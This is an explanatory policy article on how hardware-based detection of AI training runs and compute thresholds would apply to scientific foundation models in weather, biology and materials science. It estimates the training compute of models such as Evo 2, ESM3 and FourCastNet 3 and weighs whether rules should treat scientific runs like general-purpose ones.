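# Scientific foundation models and the detection of large-scale AI training

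## Why a correct detection of training can still miss a rule's target

A scientific foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on data from one or more sciences, such as weather records, protein sequences or the positions of atoms in a crystal. Researchers can adapt it to several tasks in that field. Forecasters use such models to predict the weather, biologists to study and design proteins, and chemists to screen candidate materials. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can do a wide range of unrelated tasks, today usually through language. Developers train both kinds of model on the same data-center chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and by the same basic procedure.

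Governments have begun to write rules on large-scale AI training, and researchers are looking for ways to check compliance from the chips themselves. Most of these rules are aimed at general-purpose models. A device that detects training would also correctly detect a weather model being trained, but whether that detection is useful depends on the rule's purpose.

### What happens in a training run

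A model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, in a structure that turns an input into an output. A training run is a computation that adjusts those parameters to fit data. It repeats a short cycle thousands or even millions of times. In the forward pass, the chips put a batch of examples through the model and obtain its predictions, and a formula called the loss measures how far those predictions lie from the right answers. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model and calculate, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. An update then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

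θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old)),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step.

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which gives a detector a physical difference to look for. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so training on a given amount of data takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model over it.

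The same cycle trains models on language and on scientific data. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next. For a weather model, the example is typically the state of the atmosphere at one moment and the answer is its state some hours later, taken from the historical record. Developers of protein language models commonly blank out some of the amino acids in a sequence and train the model to fill them in. A materials model may receive an arrangement of atoms and have to predict its energy and the forces on each atom, which physicists have already calculated from quantum mechanics. These models differ in internal structure, but in each case the chips compute predictions, a loss and a gradient, and then change the parameters.

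In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) saw "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and at most the code and data differ. Shavit was comparing beneficial and harmful models rather than weather and language models, and different code can leave different traces in a chip's behavior. The remark is therefore best read as a reasonable starting assumption about scientific training that measurements could overturn.

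### Counting the operations

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out from start to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, which at that speed would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips one week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips never work at peak speed throughout.

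A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run or a model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵, and a California law has one at 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler base the argument for thresholds on a chain of correlations: more training compute tends to give a lower loss, a lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend it as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it without seeing the model. Developers' obligations should then depend on a closer examination of the models above the threshold.

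Their argument concerns general-purpose models, where researchers have studied the first link in the chain closely. For specialized models, they write, a threshold makes sense only if compute and risk are strongly related in that field too. The FLOP count alone doesn't show whether they are, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is the same size whether the model trains on atmospheric data or text.

There is now pressure to lower thresholds, which could make them cover more specialized runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, the company has recommended that regulators use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

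### Why look at the chips

A developer can tell a regulator how large a training run was, but the regulator, or a rival government that has signed the same agreement, may not want to rely on the developer's word. Data and algorithms are hard to track because anyone can copy them. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule on them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

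A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to AI chips that lets someone check or enforce a rule on their use. O'Gara and colleagues include functions that manufacturers could add to existing chips through software updates, and functions in the network equipment that joins chips together. A mechanism might sign a record of how much computation a chip has done, confirm where the chip is, limit how many others it can connect to, or stop it from working without a current license. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves snapshots of the model in its memory, which inspectors later compare with the developer's own record of the training run.

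Other proposals check what the operator declares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an operator loading an AI job declares whether it is training or inference and where the model and data sit in memory, and a verifier tests the claim. Some researchers prefer not to trust the chip's own readings at all. The measurements in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) are meant for cases where an adversary may control both the chip and its host computer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) record a chip's physical trace from outside, without the operator's help.

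Many of these methods need to establish whether a chip is training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two main ways to show that a set of chips is not part of a large training run. The chips may be incapable of it, for example because their connections to other chips are too slow, or the operator may show that they spent enough of their working hours on something else. The second way is awkward for scientific institutes that train neural networks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which an operator who runs only simulations unrelated to AI could obtain a receipt stating that the chips did no AI work that month. A weather center that solves the equations of the atmosphere would qualify, but not if it also used the chips to train a neural network on atmospheric data.

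### Two ways for a flag to be wrong

The research literature tends to divide chip use by activity. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask whether software can reliably sort jobs into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. O'Gara and colleagues likewise want to separate AI from other work, and to distinguish the stages of a model's life, so that monitoring stays "appropriately targeted". Yet they also hold that hardware mechanisms should target frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. Sorting by activity does not single out those systems, because it puts a protein model in training in the same class as a language model in training.

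A detection error is a wrong judgment about whether a computation is training, such as flagging a video-rendering job or overlooking a real training run. A targeting error is a correct detection of training that the rule was not meant to cover. Engineers can reduce detection errors with better sensors, more examples and better statistics, but these don't reduce targeting errors, because the detector was already correct.

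An example with invented job counts shows how much this can matter. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 train general-purpose models, 80 train scientific models and 900 do neither, and the rule is meant for the 20 general-purpose jobs. The detector has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised jobs. It catches 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flags 3.06% of everything else (its false-positive rate). The example simplifies by applying these figures to whole jobs, when they appear to describe short stretches of chip activity, and by assuming that the detector catches scientific training as readily as any other.

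| Kind of job | Jobs (invented) | Flags from this detector | Flags from a perfect detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General-purpose training | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Scientific training | 80 | 79.1 | 80 |
| Neither | 900 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 126.4 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are training | | 78% | 100% |
| Share of flags within the rule's target | | 16% | 20% |

The detector flags about 126 jobs. About 78% of them are training, a respectable result when nine jobs in ten are something else, but only about 16% are jobs the rule targets. Roughly three quarters of the unwanted flags are targeting errors, in which the detector correctly identifies training that the rule does not target. A perfect detector would remove the rest of the unwanted flags, but this would raise the share on target only from 16% to 20%.

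The ceiling follows from the mix of jobs. If G is the number of general-purpose training jobs, S the number of scientific ones and N the number of all others, with recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of flags on target is

rG / (r(G + S) + fN).

For a perfect detector, r is 1 and f is 0, which leaves G / (G + S). This fraction doesn't depend on the detector. In a data center without scientific training, it equals 1, and detection errors are the only concern. When G and S are equal, it is one half. Making the detector more cautious doesn't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari's detector gives a probability of training, and its user can flag fewer of the 900 other jobs by requiring a higher probability. But a scientific training run should still score high, since it is training.

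The example counts jobs but ignores their size. If every scientific run in the data center fell far below a compute threshold and the general-purpose runs lay above it, a regulator who could detect training runs and also measure their size would immediately rule out the 80 scientific runs. How often targeting errors would occur in practice therefore depends heavily on how large scientific runs have become.

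The harm done by mistaken flags depends on what follows a flag. Heim and Koessler advise that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. A research institute that has to send in a short notice loses little. If an inspector has to examine every flagged job, about 107 of the 126 files in the example lead to nothing the rule was written for, and scientists have to open their work to outsiders each time. An automatic shutdown would be much worse, though it is also the least likely consequence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, repeats the judgment that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven".

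### What the rule should distinguish

The rule determines whether the 80 scientific jobs count as errors. If it is meant to cover all large training, the perfect detector in the example is on target every time. If it is meant to cover general-purpose models and, say, ten of the scientific jobs that use sensitive biological data, the detector is on target 30% of the time. Measurement cannot settle whether a rule on large-scale training should distinguish scientific runs from general-purpose ones. If it should, someone has to decide whether to make that distinction on the chip, through an inspector or in the legal definition, and which observable criteria to use.

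The legal definition of a rule's target and the method of detecting it constrain each other, because a definition can depend on properties that hardware telemetry does not show. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, covers only models that are large and also general in their data, output and uses. The telemetry in Rahman and Tajdari's study, which includes power draw, temperature and memory use, does not show what data a model learns from or what tasks it will be able to do. An inspector with access to the training records could see the data, but this would sacrifice some confidentiality. A rule that the chip itself could apply would have to depend on something that shows in its physical activity, which may not be what the drafters care about.

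There are three main views on what a rule should do. The first is that it should count all large training alike, because size is comparatively easy to verify and developers could falsely claim any exemption. The second is that it should exclude narrow scientific training, because the dangers that prompted the rules come from general capability, which a forecasting model lacks. The third is that it should leave most scientific training alone but monitor some of it, mainly in biology, more closely than its size would suggest, because a fairly small model of proteins or genomes might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

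## How large scientific training runs are

The largest published training runs in biology have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Weather models have reached roughly 10²³, and materials models seem to need less. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exclude all of these runs, while one of 10²³ would include several. Most of these totals are estimates, and the estimation method can determine whether a run near a threshold falls above or below it.

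### Estimating from the model and its data

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from can use the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is the unit into which developers cut the data. In a language model it is a word or word fragment, in a protein model usually one amino acid, and in a genome model often one nucleotide, a single letter of DNA.

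Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. *C3P* (2026), which introduces a model of gene regulation in bacteria, applies this "common heuristic" to a range of DNA models. Preparing the 26 million proteins used as input also required a second model, which was already trained. That model ran only the forward pass, so the paper uses a factor of two instead of six for this step.

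xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap Research, has 100 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same figure appears in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey by a research institute that tracks the size of AI models.

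The token count in the formula has to include repeated passes over the data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues list 771 billion tokens and 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters. With that token count, the formula gives only 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching the listed compute would take about 1.8 trillion tokens. The 771 billion figure is probably the size of the dataset, which the model would then have processed more than twice.

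Only the parameters that a model uses for each token belong in the formula. DeepSeek V3, a language model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so entering the full number would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 18.

### Estimating from the chips

An outsider may know nothing about the model but a good deal about the hardware. In that case the estimate is

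C = n × t × p × u,

where n is the number of chips, t the time in seconds, p the peak speed of one chip and u the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average.

Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, first published in 2022, is a convenient example because it sits so close to a round number. It trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, Google's own AI processors, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second. Four weeks is about 2.42 million seconds, so

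C = 32 × (2.42 × 10⁶) × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × u ≈ 2.1 × 10²² × u.

| Assumed utilization | GraphCast's training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²²? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 30% | 6.4 × 10²¹ | No |
| 40% | 8.5 × 10²¹ | No |
| 50% | 1.06 × 10²² | Yes |
| 60% | 1.28 × 10²² | Yes |

GraphCast's training total reaches 10²² operations if utilization was 47%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its language model Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that GraphCast fell slightly short, but nobody could confirm that from the chip count alone. The four-week training time is also approximate. If it was really 30 days, the total would reach 10²² at a utilization of 44%.

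Estimates that assume a standard utilization rate can also be badly wrong. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM-100B trained on 768 A100s between January 18 and June 30, 2023. At peak speed, those chips would have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the likely total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP implies a utilization of only 18%. Perhaps the code was slow, the run stopped and restarted, or the chips spent part of those months on other jobs. An outsider who assumed 40% utilization would have estimated about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above 10²⁴ and more than double the likely total.

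### Weather and climate

Most weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The usual source is ERA5, a European dataset with hourly records on a global grid. To forecast ten days or more ahead, a model predicts a few hours at a time and uses each prediction as the next input.

The early runs were small. NVIDIA and its academic partners trained the first FourCastNet in 2022 on 64 A100s in about 16 hours. Even at the chips' peak speed, this would be 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2024, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of reanalysis, forecasts and climate simulations. Its developers then adapted it to other tasks, such as predicting air pollution and ocean waves. The main stage of training took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100s, or around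 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilization.

FourCastNet 3 is much larger. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, trained it on ERA5 records from 1980 to 2016 to predict the weather six hours ahead. The model also takes in random noise, and different noise leads to different plausible forecasts, from which a forecaster can judge how likely each outcome is. The developers trained it in three stages:

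- 78 hours on 1,024 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that followed the A100
- 15 hours on 512 A100s
- 8 hours on 256 H100s

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and an A100 has 312 trillion, so FourCastNet 3's three training stages add up to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP at full utilization. The first stage accounts for 95% of this. The run exceeded 10²³ FLOP if the chips averaged more than a third of their peak speed, which is plausible but far from certain. FourCastNet 3 uses unusual operations suited to a sphere, which may run less efficiently than the standard ones in language models. The relevant peak speed would also be lower if some of the arithmetic used higher numerical precision.

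The formula based on parameters and tokens is of little help for FourCastNet 3, which applies the same parameters repeatedly across a grid of the whole globe, so each parameter is used in far more than six operations per example. The number of examples is also a poor measure of the training run's size. The 37 years of data contain only about 324,000 hourly states, which is tiny by the standards of language models, but each state has more than a million grid points with dozens of variables at each. In the first stage, the developers went through the data about ten times and had the model make 16 predictions per example, or about 53 million predictions in all.

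Bonev and colleagues also used two supercomputers, NVIDIA's Eos for the first and last stages and Perlmutter, at a US government research center, for the second. An inspector with access only to Perlmutter's records would have counted at most 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3% of the total at peak speed. To apply a threshold to the whole run, someone has to add up the work done in different places, which a detector attached to individual chips can't do alone.

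### Speed records are not run sizes

In 2025, at least two weather and climate projects reported speeds above one exaFLOP per second, or 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second. Argonne National Laboratory's AERIS, a family of weather models with up to 80 billion parameters, sustained about 10.2 exaFLOP per second on the Aurora supercomputer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's ORBIT-2, which turns coarse climate data into finer local detail, reached 4.1 exaFLOP per second on 65,536 GPUs.

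These figures are speeds, but they are easy to confuse with the size of a training run because people use "FLOPS" for both. A run's size is its speed multiplied by its duration, and a team can set a speed record in minutes. At AERIS's speed, a ten-minute run would total 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than was used to train GraphCast. A run would reach 10²³ FLOP in nearly three hours and 10²⁵ in a little over 11 days. An "exascale" run can therefore be above or below any threshold in use.

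Two public laboratories have supercomputers on which scientists could complete a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP within about a month, if they had most of the machine to themselves. Hardware is therefore no longer the obstacle, but such an allocation would be unusual because these machines serve many research groups.

### Biology

Biology has the largest scientific training runs by a wide margin. Their size is also the easiest to estimate, because many of the models closely resemble language models.

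ESM3 learns the sequence, three-dimensional structure and function of proteins together. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of each. Because laboratories have measured relatively few structures, the developers added hundreds of millions of structures and functions predicted by other software. Biohub, a biomedical research organization, now maintains the model, and its *ESM3* puts the training compute at more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers believed this was a record for biology when they released the model in 2024. They used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known one.

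A sister family, ESMC, learns from sequences alone and produces representations of existing proteins that other software can use. *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12* describes a release whose name dates it to December 2024, but a full paper followed only in June 2026. ESMC comes in three sizes, and Biohub has published two sets of compute figures for them. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists the same figure, 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, for all three, which can't be right, since the largest has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and all three processed 6.2 trillion tokens. Biohub's *ESMC 600M* lists 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest, which has 6 billion parameters. The formula supports this second figure, giving 2.2 × 10²³. A regulator who relied on the first figure would have wrongly placed the largest model below 10²³ FLOP.

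Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, predicts the next nucleotide in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers can use its predicted probabilities to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or use the model to generate new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome. Brixi and colleagues trained the larger version, with about 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens from all domains of life, but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. They trained it first on short stretches of DNA, then on progressively longer ones, up to a million nucleotides.

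*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) estimates that training the model took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is exactly what the formula gives, and it leaves out the additional computation that long sequences require. NVIDIA says the model was trained on 2,048 H100s, which would take about 32 days at 40% utilization. The paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, more than a year after the model's release.

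The largest biology run announced in 2026 with a public total, which trained the EDEN family of models, is slightly smaller. The British company Basecamp Research trained EDEN with NVIDIA and academic partners, using DNA the company had collected from soil, water and other environments around the world. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues (2026) used EDEN to design enzymes that insert long pieces of DNA at chosen places in the human genome, as well as short proteins that kill bacteria. Half of the enzymes they tested worked in human cells.

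The largest EDEN model has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Basecamp Research reports 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 NVIDIA Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The formula leaves out some of the operations that relate distant tokens to each other, which may explain part of the difference. The company calls the run "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", but outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times as much.

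EDEN has the same basic structure as Meta's Llama language models. Its developers chose this structure after comparing it with two alternatives. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that it made better use of additional compute as the models grew. So the largest biology run of 2026 resembles a language model's training run in both its size and the calculations it performs.

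These few models are far from typical. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Most of the biology models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI found compute estimates for only a small subset, and these range from 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single A100 can perform in minutes, to 10²⁴ FLOP. About one in five of the models adapts an existing one, and 58 build on ESM-2, an older protein language model. The adaptation run may be tiny, even though the final model depends on a much larger earlier run.

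Universities, which publish their work, developed most of the models in this database. Epoch AI has little insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies train for their own use, so a larger private run could exist without appearing in these figures.

### Materials

Google DeepMind's materials model GNoME, published in 2023, predicts the energy of a crystal and thus whether it would be stable. Its developers used the model to propose new crystals, checked the promising ones with quantum-mechanical calculations, and retrained it on the results. After several rounds, they had found about 380,000 new materials that should be stable.

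More recent models also predict the forces on individual atoms, which lets chemists simulate how a material or molecule changes over time. Meta's UMA (2025) was trained on about half a billion arrangements of atoms, including crystals, molecules and catalysts. Oak Ridge's HydraGNN project has trained similar models on more than 150 million arrangements and tested its software on thousands of GPUs at a time. As with AERIS, the number of chips in such a test doesn't indicate the size of a training run.

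A rough upper limit for UMA's training compute is 10²² FLOP. The medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any given arrangement of atoms, and the training data contain around 30 billion atoms. If each atom counts as a token, the formula gives 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one pass through the data. This is too low, because the model does separate calculations for each pair of neighboring atoms, needs additional steps to obtain the forces, and may be trained on the data more than once. Multiplying by several hundred to correct for this seems reasonable, and even multiplying by a thousand would give only 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

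Much of the computing in this field goes into producing data. Meta and its partners used about 6 billion processor-core hours to produce OMol25, one of UMA's training datasets. This was ordinary scientific computing on general-purpose processors, so it would not count toward a training threshold, and a detector on AI chips would not detect it.

### The models against the thresholds

Rules and proposals set very different thresholds for training compute. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the Californian one is 10²⁶, while a 2023 American executive order set one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In the table, the totals for the four weather models assume 40% utilization, and the last three rows are language models for comparison.

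| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (2022) | Weather | 5 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No | No | No |
| GraphCast (2022) | Weather | 9 × 10²¹ | Borderline | No | No | No | No |
| Aurora (2024) | Weather | 6 × 10²¹ | No | No | No | No | No |
| FourCastNet 3 (2025) | Weather | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes | Borderline | No | No | No |
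| UMA, medium (2025) | Materials | Probably under 10²² | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | Biology | 6 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ESM3, 98B (2024) | Biology | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ESMC, 6B (2024) | Biology | 2.37 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evo 2, 40B (2025) | Biology | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EDEN, 28B (2026) | Biology | 1.95 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
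| OLMo 2, 13B (2024) | Language | 4.37 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Language | 3.28 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405B (2024) | Language | 3.64 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Three biology training runs have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, though ESM3 did so only narrowly. Weather runs have clearly exceeded 10²² FLOP and may have exceeded 10²³, while UMA probably stayed below all of these thresholds. No scientific run is close enough to 10²⁵ FLOP for uncertainty in the estimates to affect whether it crossed that threshold. Evo 2 would have to have used more than four times the compute its developers calculate to reach it.

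According to Epoch AI, the largest biology training runs still use roughly 100 times less compute than frontier runs. The gap to some leading models may be smaller. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest language models of 2024, took 16 times as much compute as the biology model Evo 2. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, at less than 10²⁶ FLOP, took less than 45 times as much. By either measure, a compute threshold set within the gap would separate scientific runs from frontier runs fairly cleanly for now.

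The gap disappears when scientific models are compared with smaller general-purpose models. DeepSeek V3, which was among the strongest openly available language models at its release, took only about one and a half times as much compute as Evo 2. OLMo 2 took less than a fifth as much as Evo 2, so no compute threshold could include OLMo 2 and exclude Evo 2. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up with more efficient language models will at some point reach the large biology runs, and will then be unable to tell the two apart by FLOP count.

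### How fast the runs are growing

Biological models remain below 10²⁵ FLOP because growth in their training compute has slowed, and that slowdown may not last. In its 2024 survey, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the record would have risen from xTrimoPGLM's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2023 to more than 10²⁵ by the end of 2024.

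*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which draws on a larger Epoch AI dataset, describes rapid growth in the training compute of biology models from 2017 to 2021 and a "notable slowdown" afterward. Epoch AI then fitted trends to the models that were among the top four by compute at the time. For protein language models, growth slowed around May 2021 to a factor of 3.7 a year. For specialized models, such as those that predict only the structure of a protein, it slowed around May 2022 to a factor of 2.2 a year.

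These rates are quite uncertain. The likely range is 2.0 to 6.0 for protein language models and 1.1 to 7.4 for specialized models. The trends are based on only 18 and 17 models respectively, because fewer than half of the models in the dataset have compute estimates. When Epoch AI used the top ten models instead of the top four, the rate for protein language models fell to 2.7, with a range that includes no growth. The statistical evidence suggests a break in the trend rather than steady growth throughout, but it is not conclusive. Missing data are a smaller concern, since a model far above the trend would probably have attracted attention.

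The individual records also suggest slow growth. From xTrimoPGLM in mid-2023 to Evo 2 in February 2025, the largest known biology run grew a little less than fourfold, or somewhat more than twofold a year. EDEN, announced almost a year later, didn't exceed Evo 2. Had the record grown by a factor of 3.7 a year from Evo 2 onward, a biology run would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP around the spring of 2026. At a factor of 2.2 a year, this would happen around the start of 2027.

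Comparable trends for weather and materials are harder to establish. FourCastNet 3 appeared nearly three and a half years after the first FourCastNet and had about 260 times as much computing capacity, measured at peak speed. That is about a fivefold increase each year, but it compares only two models from the same line of work. Aurora, which appeared a year before FourCastNet 3, used far less, so developers' budgets and choices evidently matter as much as any general trend.

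One explanation for the slowdown in biology is that larger models were learning little more from the available data than smaller ones. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) reports that the loss of protein language models levels off at about the same point across very different sizes. The researchers trained a model with 35 million parameters that reached a perplexity of 11.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids over which a model's prediction is spread at each position. The figures reported for ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters and xTrimoPGLM with 100 billion were 11.0 and 10.8, a small improvement for such an increase in size. The researchers acknowledge that differences in the tests make the comparison inexact.

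ESMC is evidence against a general limit. Biohub found that how well its models captured the three-dimensional structure of proteins kept improving predictably with more compute, up to the largest model. The 6-billion-parameter ESMC also clearly outperformed the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. A model can learn much more about structure while its average guess at a hidden amino acid barely improves, so different results on the two measures are compatible. ESMC's developers also had far more varied data, including about 2 billion groups of related sequences from one source.

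Epoch AI also thinks biological models are limited more by the amount and quality of data than by compute. If so, new data could bring back faster growth. Basecamp Research collected its own data, and EDEN became one of the largest biology runs as a result. In October 2026, Biohub, the US Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and several companies announced a much larger effort. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) describes a commitment of $1.8 billion in funding, data, computation and measurement technology to build an open resource for models that predict how cells respond to drugs and other interventions. The Department of Energy's share is more than $500 million over five years, and the department already owns the supercomputers on which AERIS and ORBIT-2 set their records.

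## The case for counting all large training alike

The simplest rule on large-scale training would apply to every run above a certain size, whatever the model is for. A weather center and a chatbot company that each used 10²⁵ FLOP would have the same duties. Hardly anyone defends this view in its pure form, but most of the arguments for it come from Shavit, whose monitoring scheme could also enforce rules on training data or test scores, and from Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds only for general-purpose models. The 2023 American executive order partly took this approach. Its main threshold covered "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it had a separate, much lower threshold for biology.

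### What a size rule doesn't need to ask

A single multiplication on a chip does not reveal whether the numbers came from a novel or from air pressure over the Atlantic. Heim and Koessler point out that the total number of operations is much easier to establish, even for an outsider such as a company that rents out chips. Developers have to estimate that total in advance to budget for the run, so a rule based on it can take effect before the model exists.

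This argument is strong when a chip or a cloud provider has to apply the rule unaided, but weaker when an inspector can also examine the data, the code and the developer's records, which all contain evidence of what the training is for. Shavit's scheme would let a verifier establish some properties of the training data, such as whether a language model was trained on code for cyberattacks.

Shavit also treats the difficulty of telling runs apart as a problem to solve. Governments that can't distinguish harmful models from useful ones might end up "repressing the development of beneficial applications", and Shavit sees signs of this in the American export controls of October 2022, which denied China high-performance chips partly because some might have military uses. Shavit bases a better arrangement on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if they run for longer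 in a different configuration, material for bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the first use while restricting the second. The comparison only partly supports a size rule, because uranium's enrichment level is closely tied to whether it would work in a bomb, whereas a FLOP count has no such tie to what a model can do.

A second argument is that exempting scientific training would give developers a reason to call a general-purpose model scientific, perhaps after adding a large collection of chemistry papers to its training data. A rule based on size removes that incentive but gives developers a reason to keep the run small or make it look small. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds encourage developers to use less compute to avoid scrutiny. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a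 weaker, and so less risky, model.

That reply doesn't cover every case. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, developers can reach similar capabilities with much less compute by reusing an existing model or by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers also have room to understate their compute, since the rules barely specify which operations count. Even so, false claims about the size of a training run seem easier to catch than false claims about its purpose, because a verifier can compare the claimed FLOP total with the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

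The third argument is that a cluster can switch overnight from training a climate model to training a language model, so a permanent exemption for scientific facilities would be risky. One answer is to regulate the capacity of the cluster. The US Commerce Department proposed this in September 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which covered computing clusters as well as models. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the cluster threshold as 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections of at least 300 gigabits a second. About 100,000 H100s have that peak speed, and at 40% utilization they would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

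A building or institution might suddenly switch to a different kind of training, which is a good reason not to exempt it. That possibility is a weaker reason to treat all training runs alike, because an exemption could cover a single run and expire when that run ends.

### A flag as the start of an inquiry

Heim and Koessler propose a threshold as a first filter. Crossing it would alert the regulator and require the developer to study the model's risks. If tests then showed that some precautions were unnecessary, the developer could drop them.

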